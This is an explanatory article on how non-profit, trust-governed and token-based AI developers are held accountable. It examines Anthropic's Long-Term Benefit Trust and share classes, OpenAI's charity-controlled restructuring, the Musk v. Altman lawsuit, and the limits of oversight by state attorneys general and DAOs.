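# Accountability in non-profit and decentralised organisations that develop AI

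## What accountability means when an AI developer has no ordinary owners

Most companies belong to shareholders, who elect the directors and can replace them. Some organisations that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have no shareholders, or have shareholders whose votes do not decide who runs the organisation. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust with no financial stake in the business elects and removes most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Bittensor is a computer network that pays people in its own digital currency for supplying AI models and computing power. The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance) is a group of crypto projects that agreed in 2024 to merge their currencies into one.

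The people in charge of non-profit and decentralised organisations are often stewards, who decide on behalf of a purpose or a community and do not own what they run. A steward can be wise and honest without being accountable, because accountability concerns what happens when somebody else thinks the steward is wrong.

### An actor and a forum

In everyday use, "accountable" is mostly a compliment. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, likened the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning that an observer can check. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor (a person or an organisation) and a forum (such as a court, parliament or auditor). The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

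The definition excludes an organisation that publishes reports when it likes, to nobody in particular, because it has neither an obligation nor a forum. It also excludes briefings, where the forum can listen but not ask questions. The requirement for consequences is contested. Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough, while Bovens insists that sanctions must at least be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information. Sanctions can include a veto or a ruined reputation as well as fines or dismissal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a fault and leave a parliament to act on it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* keeps the same sequence of explanation, debate and consequences, but allows the duty to explain to be moral or practical rather than formal. This matters for organisations with few formal duties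 to outsiders, though a purely moral duty is the easiest to abandon.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency, participation and control through financial incentives. Transparency can inform a forum but does not create one, so a public ledger of a group's transactions, however complete, does not by itself make the group accountable. Consulting people before a decision is participation, whereas accountability requires the decider to justify the result afterwards. Financial incentives can control behaviour without anyone explaining anything. For example, an investor who sells up in disgust may discipline the management, even though nobody has had to give that investor a reason.

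Bovens was looking for gaps in the government of the European Union, where parliaments, courts and auditors could already act as forums. A private AI developer starts with fewer forums. Company law, charity law and its own founding documents create most of them, so the wording of those laws and documents matters a great deal. Bovens's definition also requires two separate parties, and separate legal entities can have largely the same directors. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly every director of the OpenAI Foundation also sits on the board of the company it controls.

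### What shareholders can do

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can usually vote them out. The directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else or for a purpose. A director who steers a contract to a relative's firm breaches the duty of loyalty, and one who approves a merger without reading the papers may breach the duty of care.

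A duty has little effect unless someone has the right to enforce it. The right to bring a particular claim to court is called "standing". Shareholders have standing to bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Shareholders can therefore both remove directors and sue them, and they have a reason to do so because they lose money when directors do badly.

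Plenty of companies fall short of this textbook version. Founders often keep shares with extra votes. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, it was 15 out of 31. Investors in such a company may never be able to outvote the founder, although they can still sue or sell their shares. It would therefore be a little unfair to fault charities and token networks for missing a standard that about half of newly listed technology companies do not obviously meet either.

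### The missing owner of a charity

A charity has no shareholders because a non-profit organisation may make a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann put this rule at the centre of his 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. The organisation can pay reasonable salaries, but it must put any remaining money back into its work.

Hansmann's theory of contract failure explains why anyone would want a rule that stops managers from keeping an organisation's profits. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* still ranks it as the leading economic theory of why non-profits exist. Someone who gives money for famine relief abroad cannot see whether the food arrived, and a firm with owners could deliver less and keep the difference. Managers who cannot keep the difference have less reason to cheat, so donors can trust them more. *A New Theory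 of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) finds the theory elegant but dated. It argues that university rankings now tell students a great deal about colleges, and that most dental practices run for profit even though patients are badly placed to judge the work. It explains the success of non-profits by the pull of a shared purpose instead. The older theory probably still applies to AI to some extent, since outsiders have little means of checking whether a developer skimped on its safety tests.

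Because nobody may take a charity's profits, nobody gains financially by exposing bad managers. No investor buys up a badly run charity to replace its board, and charity boards commonly choose their own successors. In the United States, the oversight that shareholders would provide in a company falls mainly to the state attorney general, who can investigate a charity and take its directors to court but has many other duties. Donors and the people a charity serves usually lack standing to sue.

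### Companies with a purpose, and trusts above them

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of those the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is the company that the OpenAI Foundation controls.

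The public cannot enforce this, although it sounds like a promise to them. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders may sue over how the directors strike the balance, and only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's expected flotation. At that valuation, 2% would be worth $30 billion, while $2 million would be about one part in 750,000 of the company. Listing would therefore make a suit possible for many investors who could never have met the 2% test.

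Such a lawsuit is hard to win. The directors satisfy their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would ..." Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This matters because Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

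The company's duty to explain itself is also limited. At least every two years, it must give its shareholders a statement of how it has promoted the public benefit, with facts and an assessment. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards for measuring progress towards them. The company need not show the statement to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

A recent ruling shows how much the balancing duty weakens shareholders' power over directors. When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, judges ask whether they sought the best price reasonably available, a test known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The law firm Cooley (2026) reported that on 29 July 2026 Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook declined to apply that test to a PBC because its directors have to weigh more than price. This gives directors more freedom to protect the company's purpose,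 but it takes away shareholders' simplest standard for judging a sale without giving anyone else such a standard.

A purpose trust can choose some of the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can take them to court. A purpose trust exists to achieve a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so someone else has to enforce it. Anthropic's trust is of this type, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which took effect in August 2025, uses the term "enforcer" for a person the trust document appoints to enforce the trust. If no enforcer is willing and able to serve, the state's Court of Chancery can appoint one. The trust document may give the enforcer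 or someone else the exclusive right to sue.

Unless the trust document rules it out, anyone whose interest in the trust's purpose goes beyond that of the general public may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The neighbours might qualify if a small trust maintains a garden, but it is not obvious who would qualify when the purpose is as broad as the benefit of humanity.

### Tokens, DAOs and the people who hold the keys

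Token networks have a different accountability gap. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep synchronised without a single operator. A token is a tradable digital unit on that record and may carry voting rights. In token voting, each person's weight depends on the tokens they hold or borrow, so someone with a thousand tokens has a thousand times the voting weight of someone with one.

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that holds assets and makes decisions through blockchain programs, usually by token voting. Some programs carry out the result of a vote automatically, but many decisions still need a person to act. Often the DAO uses a multisig, a blockchain account whose transactions need signatures from a set number of key holders, such as three out of five. If the money is held in a multisig, a vote to spend it may only be a request that the signers can refuse.

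Many projects also have a foundation, which is a legal entity without shareholders. A board runs it under its founding documents, and it often holds the project's money, brand and keys. A foundation, company or association can serve as a DAO's legal wrapper, which lets the DAO sign contracts and pay taxes, and shields its members from liability. Some DAOs have no wrapper.

Token holders resemble the owners that a charity lacks, because they have money at stake and can vote, but a token is not a share. Unless a contract or founding document provides otherwise, the people who run the project may owe token holders no fiduciary duty, and there may be no legal entity to sue.

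Bovens discusses a version of this problem as "the problem of many hands", where an outsider struggles to work out who should answer for a decision because many people contributed to it. Courts often avoid the problem by holding the organisation itself to account, but they can do this only if the organisation exists in law. Otherwise they have to hold members responsible, either each for their own part or any one of them for the whole. Bovens thought it hard to justify making one member answer for everybody, except in special circumstances such as a small body that decides collectively, like a cabinet. A DAO with thousands of voters, many of them anonymous, is very different from such a body.

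### Four questions

Bovens's definition leads to four questions about any of these organisations: who makes the decisions, to whom they must explain them, who can remove them, and who can sue them. The table gives typical answers, mainly under American law, though some charters and trust documents set different rules.

| | Ordinary company | Charity | Purpose trust above a PBC | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
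| **Who decides?** | Directors | Directors or trustees | The PBC's directors, some or most of whom the trustees elect | Token holders by vote, often alongside multisig signers and a foundation's board |
| **Who must hear why?** | Shareholders | State authorities, mainly through regular filings | Shareholders, at least every two years; trustees, where the charter gives them a right to notice | Nobody, unless the DAO's rules or its wrapper's founding documents require it |
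| **Who can remove the deciders?** | Shareholders | The board itself, a court, or members if there are any | Trustees, for the directors they elect; shareholders, for the rest; the trust document governs removal of trustees | Token holders, where the programs or founding documents give them that power |
| **Who can sue them?** | Shareholders | Mainly the state attorney general | Shareholders above the threshold, over the directors' balancing; the enforcer, over the trust | Often unclear, especially without a wrapper |

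In an ordinary company, the same group is the answer to three of the four questions. In other organisations, different groups hold these powers. An attorney general can take a charity's directors to court but has no vote on who replaces them. Trustees can dismiss a PBC's directors, but the right to sue over the balance of interests belongs to shareholders, who may care more about the share price than the purpose. Dividing the powers makes them harder for any one faction to capture, but it also makes it easier for each group to assume that another is overseeing the organisation.

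### Money, rules and models

What the account is about also matters. Bovens distinguishes accounts of finances, procedures and results, which for an AI developer correspond roughly to its money, its rules and its models.

Money is the easiest to check, because auditors know how to do it and blockchains make many payments public. Accountability for rules concerns who may rewrite the charter, the trust document or the voting system. A group that loses a dispute over these rules may also lose the power it needs to win later ones.

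Accountability for models covers which models an organisation trains, how it tests them and whether it releases them. The forum that judges these decisions needs technical skill and access to unreleased systems. Its remedies can also come too late. Shareholders or trustees can dismiss a board the day after a release, but if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a new board cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

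An organisation can do well on one aspect of accountability and badly on another. A token network may make every payment public but have nobody responsible for explaining why it released a model. The directors of a public benefit corporation face much greater legal risk from a contract that enriches one of them than from a dangerous training run, which they can defend as an informed and disinterested judgement about how to balance competing interests.

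## The case for appointed trustees, and how Anthropic's trust works

The directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but the shareholders who elect them have little reason to reward it. Anthropic's answer was to hand most of the electing to people who own no part of the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill four of the seven seats on the board. Since 19 November 2026 it has held that power over a publicly traded company, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

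### People with nothing to gain

Anthropic's case starts with externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal for people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but someone harmed by a model they have never used can't. When it introduced the trust, Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance serves the public worse as externalities grow, and that AI might produce larger ones than anything before it. Governments often use regulation to deal with externalities, but the company thought the law was lagging too far behind the technology.

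Becoming a public benefit corporation solved only part of the problem, because directors would still have answered only to stockholders. Directors also often receive shares as pay, so they are mostly under pressure to raise the share price. Anthropic wanted the trust to counter that pressure, and described it as "a different kind of stockholder", one that votes for directors but has no financial stake in the result.

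The trustees are hard to buy because the trust's share has no economic rights. If a bidder offers ordinary shareholders more than the market price, many will accept whatever they think of the bidder's safety record, but a trustee gains nothing from the offer. The trustees must also use their powers for the purpose the trust shares with Anthropic, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

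Because there are only five trustees, they can also meet at short notice and read material that a company could never put to a public vote, such as test results for an unreleased model or a report on a security hole. Whoever appoints them can look for relevant knowledge that most shareholders lack, which in Anthropic's case meant backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

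The argument explains why trustees would lack a reason to do harm, but not why they would work hard to prevent it. A shareholder who ignores a failing board loses money, whereas an inattentive trustee loses some reputation at most. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such consequential decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Anthropic might not disagree, since it called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer it as an example to others.

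### What the trustees can do

The trust's main power comes from a single Class T share. This share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board, according to the S-1, the registration statement the company filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The share carries no vote on other stockholder business.

Anthropic phased in this power. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, describe the steps in a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years even if it missed the milestones. It reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as its products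 affect more of society. The delay also gave it time to fix any flaws in the design before the trustees controlled the board.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms. They elect their own successors, much as the board of a non-profit hospital does, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

Trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examines the charter in force shortly before the flotation and gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees may also ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid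 clearly unreasonable expense.

In Bovens's terms, the trust is a forum for the directors it elects, since it can demand information, form a judgement and dismiss them. But it is not a second board. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) pointed out that the trustees are expressly denied authority over daily management or strategy in the S-1. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, overstated the trust's formal powers when it described the trust as able to block important decisions. A trustee who hears that the company is about to transfer a powerful model can advise against it, or join the other trustees in replacing directors and hope that the new ones act in time.

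It is not clear that the board would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on that question. At OpenAI, by contrast, a safety committee is authorised in writing to halt a release.

### Five classes of share

The S-1 describes five classes of stock, which separate a financial stake in Anthropic from control over it.

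| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| **N** | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for directors the trust does not choose | No |
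| **T** | The trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the change was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. In September the company was asking its shareholders to approve it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

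The founders' share of Anthropic's equity is much smaller than their share of the vote. Lichtenberg reports from the S-1 that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares overall, of which each founder owns about 1.4% and all seven about 10%. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, had put the stake of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, at about 2%. Rounding might explain the difference, but the share counts support the lower figure. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, they would together own about 2% of Anthropic and still hold 50.1% of the general vote.

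Class F votes as a block, and a majority of the continuing founders decides how. A majority currently requires four founders. If they cannot form one, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so two of the last three founders could in principle direct just over half the votes. Lichtenberg notes that the trust's share has no expiry date.

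Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The trust would have more power over board elections than any other single party, although public shareholders would fill the remaining seats and decide all general votes. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all their directors at once. Companies once widely used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers.

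### The contested seat

The trustees do not fully control the trust's majority on the board. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by TechCrunch, explains that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trustees appoint this director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trustees therefore control three seats on their own and the founders normally control three, while the seventh may depend on the employees' vote.

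Nasdaq usually expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee. According to KSL, Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee, which can challenge the trust's choice.

There is a decent case for involving employees in choosing directors. They know more than outsiders about how the company treats safety, and their vote could stop a few trustees from imposing a director whom nobody else at the company trusts. But employees work for the executives whom the directors supervise, and any who own shares have the financial interest that Anthropic tried to keep out of the trust.

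The trustees can also lose their majority on the board when a seat is empty. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in late October. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, though directors do not vote as delegates of whoever elected them. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director without a conflict of interest. So for about five months the trustees did not use their right to elect a majority, and Dario Amodei, whom the board is supposed to supervise, held the casting vote.

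### Amending or ending the trust

The designers wanted a trust that investors could not dismantle at a crucial moment but that could still be fixed. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they described several ways to change it. The trustees and the stockholders can amend it together. The trustees and the directors could also amend it, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, presumably because the trustees would then be negotiating with directors they had elected. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also act without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe and says that the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power.

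The failsafe worried early critics. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If a few big investors could assemble the supermajority, they could take away the trustees' power as soon as the trustees used it against their wishes.

Anthropic's charter turned out to offer more protection than this suggested. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an earlier version, which required a stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board to change the trust's powers in the charter. On a board of seven, that would mean six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. In the September 2026 version, loops found no way for other stockholders to override the trust. Even converting the Class T share into common stock required the trust's consent. Any override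 would then have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public, and if the agreement contains one, the charter offers little protection.

If the failsafe requires a supermajority of the general stockholder vote and Class F counts towards it, neither outside investors nor the founders could use it alone. All the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote, and the founders own some of them. Class F and their own Class A shares would give the founders about 55%, which is a majority but less than a typical supermajority. The table shows how many of the remaining Class A votes the founders would need at different thresholds, which are illustrative and not Anthropic's own.

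| Supermajority required | Other Class A votes needed now | Needed after the founders give away 80% of their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 26% | 32% |
| 75% | 44% | 49% |
| 85% | 67% | 69% |

These percentages are upper limits, because the calculation counts the non-voting Class N shares as voting shares. The founders' actual share of Class A is higher, so they would need somewhat less help. At a two-thirds threshold, employees and friendly early backers might be enough. At 85%, the founders would have to persuade most of the other voting shareholders. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them, which would make the employees more important than any outside investor.

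On these assumptions, the early critics' fear is out of date, and the founders who created the trust are now the people best placed to end it. Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes, and other investors could override the trust only if the founders supported them or were deadlocked. In a deadlock, Class F votes would be split in the same proportions as Class A votes, so an override at a 75% threshold would need 75% of the Class A votes.

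Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to another holder. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if the new holder had no duty to the mission. This protection is limited because those provisions are hard to enforce in court.

### What the trustees have done

The trust's visible record is mostly appointments. In October 2026 the three serving directors it had appointed were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who later worked in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who was appointed in April. Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings was the lead independent director, so the trust's appointees held the posts with most responsibility for checking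 management. All three are experienced executives, and none has a background in AI safety research.

Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell when it announced his appointment, and loops worked out by elimination that the trust had. The trust has no duty to make public filings about its agreement, and Anthropic's announcements of new directors and trustees include little about how often the trustees meet, what they ask for or whether they have ever disagreed with the company.

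The trustees might naturally have intervened in two of Anthropic's decisions in 2026. In February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and it later limited the release of its Mythos model. The powers described above give the trustees no vote on either decision, though they may have advised the company privately. The change of policy on pausing seems to have lasted. Mowshowitz takes the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

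### Who checks the trustees?

A body that chooses its own successors can drift towards people who think alike, and no outsider can vote them out. The trust's designers reply that one-year terms make each trustee face the others' judgement regularly. Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. The other trustees then were Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty.

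The trust's weakness is more likely to be inexperience than trustees holding on to office, because new trustees with other jobs must judge founders who have been at the company from the beginning. The trust has also lost Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Good governance may be mostly what the job needs, since the trustees' task is to choose directors, but knowledge of AI safety was part of the original argument for having trustees.

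Former trustees made no complaints in the public statements that Anthropic released. When Zachary Robinson, one of the first five trustees, left, he praised the leadership's commitment to safety and said it had endured as the company grew. Such praise is weak evidence because people tend to offer it when they leave, especially in a company announcement, although a trustee who felt ignored could have said less.

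The secrecy around the trust is harder to defend. Its terms were still undisclosed when Bilanz published its report on 22 October 2026, four days before the S-1. Confidentiality is a poor reason to hide the rules about who can overrule the trustees, though it is a good reason to keep their briefing papers private. loops also wanted Anthropic to publish a separate voting agreement, which might commit the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The S-1 made much more of the structure public, but Anthropic produced it because it was selling shares. By then it had been presenting the trust as a safeguard for humanity for more than three years.

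The charge that the trustees' power is only nominal is hard to settle, because a power to dismiss directors can change how they behave even if it is never used. Trustees who take no public action may be satisfied, persuasive in private or passive. The board seat that stayed empty for months is some evidence of passivity, because choosing directors is the one task that is plainly theirs.

The founders' position is a more serious problem. Anthropic's S-1, in a passage that KSL quotes, describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Stewards in the strict sense decide without owning, but the founders' combined stake would be worth about $150 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Their pledges to give most of it away reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it. In their defence, the founders chose to create the trust and gave it a share that will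 outlast their own. The hardest test would come if the trustees wanted to replace directors who supported the founders. The founders could then contest one of the seats through the nominating committee and, with enough allies, might try to change the trust itself.

Only Anthropic and its investors have a clear way to make the trustees do their job. The trust's designers write in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They do not list the general public, whose lack of bargaining power was the reason for creating the trust. If the trustees neglected the public in favour of profit, the company and stockholders who gained from it would have the clearest right to sue.

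## The case for charities supervised by the state, and OpenAI's record

Anthropic's trust relies on the company and its investors for enforcement, whereas charity law relies on a state official. In Delaware, which has about a million residents, that official is the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who represents the people a non-profit exists to benefit. In OpenAI's case those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

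### Why a public official should police a charity

The argument for state supervision starts with who owns a charity's assets. Donors have given their money away, and the directors only look after it. The law commits the money to a purpose, and taxpayers have usually contributed too, through tax relief. If the assets in effect belong to the public, an official who answers to the public should check how the directors use them.

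An attorney general is also more independent than most overseers, because a charity's directors can't choose, pay or dismiss the official who supervises them. An attorney general who suspects wrongdoing can demand documents, object to a large transfer of assets, or ask a court to remove directors and make them repay money.

At OpenAI this supervision may extend to safety, because a charity controls the company. The campaign Not For Private Gain argued in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that attorneys general could intervene if the charity's directors kept company directors who undermined the mission, or released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The campaign's contributors include staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. Charity law gives attorneys general no such power over a company that no charity controls.

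Delaware and California both supervise OpenAI's charity, Delaware because the charity is incorporated there and California because it oversees out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI shows one drawback of relying on state officials. Its preamble emphasises the thousands of jobs and the tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and OpenAI's first commitment is to keep its headquarters there. California's attorney general can reasonably care about jobs in the state, but a state that wants a large employer to grow may not be the best judge of whether that employer should slow down.

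### Why donors and the public usually cannot sue

A donor who has made an unconditional gift generally has no right to control it. The exceptions are mostly for people with a closer legal connection to the charity. For example, a donor may have reserved rights in a written agreement, and a director can often sue fellow directors.

A charity usually serves too many people to identify them all. If any of them could sue, the charity might spend its donations on lawyers, and courts might give it contradictory orders. OpenAI would be an extreme case because its beneficiaries include everyone on Earth. Leaving enforcement to one official, the attorney general, avoids these problems. But an attorney general who is busy, cautious or friendly with the charity may not pursue a good claim, and courts will seldom order one to sue.

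### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to the Associated Press (2026). He later sued the organisation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for breach of a charitable trust (a duty to use property for a particular charitable purpose). He also accused Microsoft, a major investor, of helping them. According to Michigan Public (2026), Musk wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the non-profit, to remove Altman and Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit business.

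Musk needed to show that his gifts had created a trust. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that he had given the money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce." If general statements about a charity's mission could create a trust, many donors to non-profit AI developers could claim a right to sue.

The court never decided whether there was a trust. Musk had three years to bring the claim, and according to Daily Journal, the two sides disagreed about when that period began. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case early because the dates were a question of fact for the jury.

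After a trial in Oakland that began on 27 April 2026, the nine jurors found unanimously on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors had answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* noted that the verdict therefore left open whether donors to non-profit AI labs have standing to challenge a conversion. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Even if he won on the time limit, the appeal might only send the charity claims back for another trial.

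Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, would have had no difficulty establishing standing. But MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that he asked the judge to remove him from Musk's case. Musk runs a competing AI business, which was a good reason to keep a distance. Courts restrict private suits against charities partly because the plaintiff's motives may have little to do with the charity's purpose.

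### What the non-profit kept

The attorneys general had already reached their own settlement with OpenAI, without a trial. Until 2025 the non-profit managed the whole business through a subsidiary that limited investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation should run the business while the non-profit focused on charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

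Jennings had begun her review that October, and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal. Bonta also investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its proposal to end the non-profit's control, a change that the Delaware Department of Justice credits to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first proposal and the result. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.

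| | Before | First proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-profit's control** | Management of the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appointment of directors and approval of safety and security decisions |
| **Does the mission outrank profit?** | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| **Who governs AGI?** | The non-profit | The company | The company, subject to the non-profit's powers above |
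| **Non-profit's financial stake** | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The attorneys general clearly improved on the first proposal, though the non-profit lost a great deal compared with the old structure. Not For Private Gain called the result both contrary to the charity's mission and a substantial improvement on the original plan, and both judgements are defensible. The old right to profits above the caps is particularly hard to value, because it would have been worthless if OpenAI had done moderately well and worth an enormous amount if AGI had made it the richest company in history.

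The right to more shares creates a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees do not have. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, receives them only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would encourage the Foundation to favour speed when caution might serve the public better. The directors would not receive the money themselves, but people who run charities can want more money for good causes as strongly as others want it for themselves.

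### What the agreements require

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. While it holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares, or create most kinds of new shares that carry votes for directors.

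According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still control the board through Class N. It would still appoint the directors after a sale, but investors could remove them much more easily.

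On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is much stricter than the ordinary legal requirement that a public benefit corporation balance its mission against other interests. A director cannot defend a hasty release by saying that investors needed the revenue. But the rule does not compel caution, because a director who sincerely believes that humanity gains from having OpenAI's models sooner, or from OpenAI beating a less careful rival, could vote for the same release and cite the mission.

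The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee enforces these priorities. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that contain the details, so outsiders cannot tell how much counts as "safety and security".

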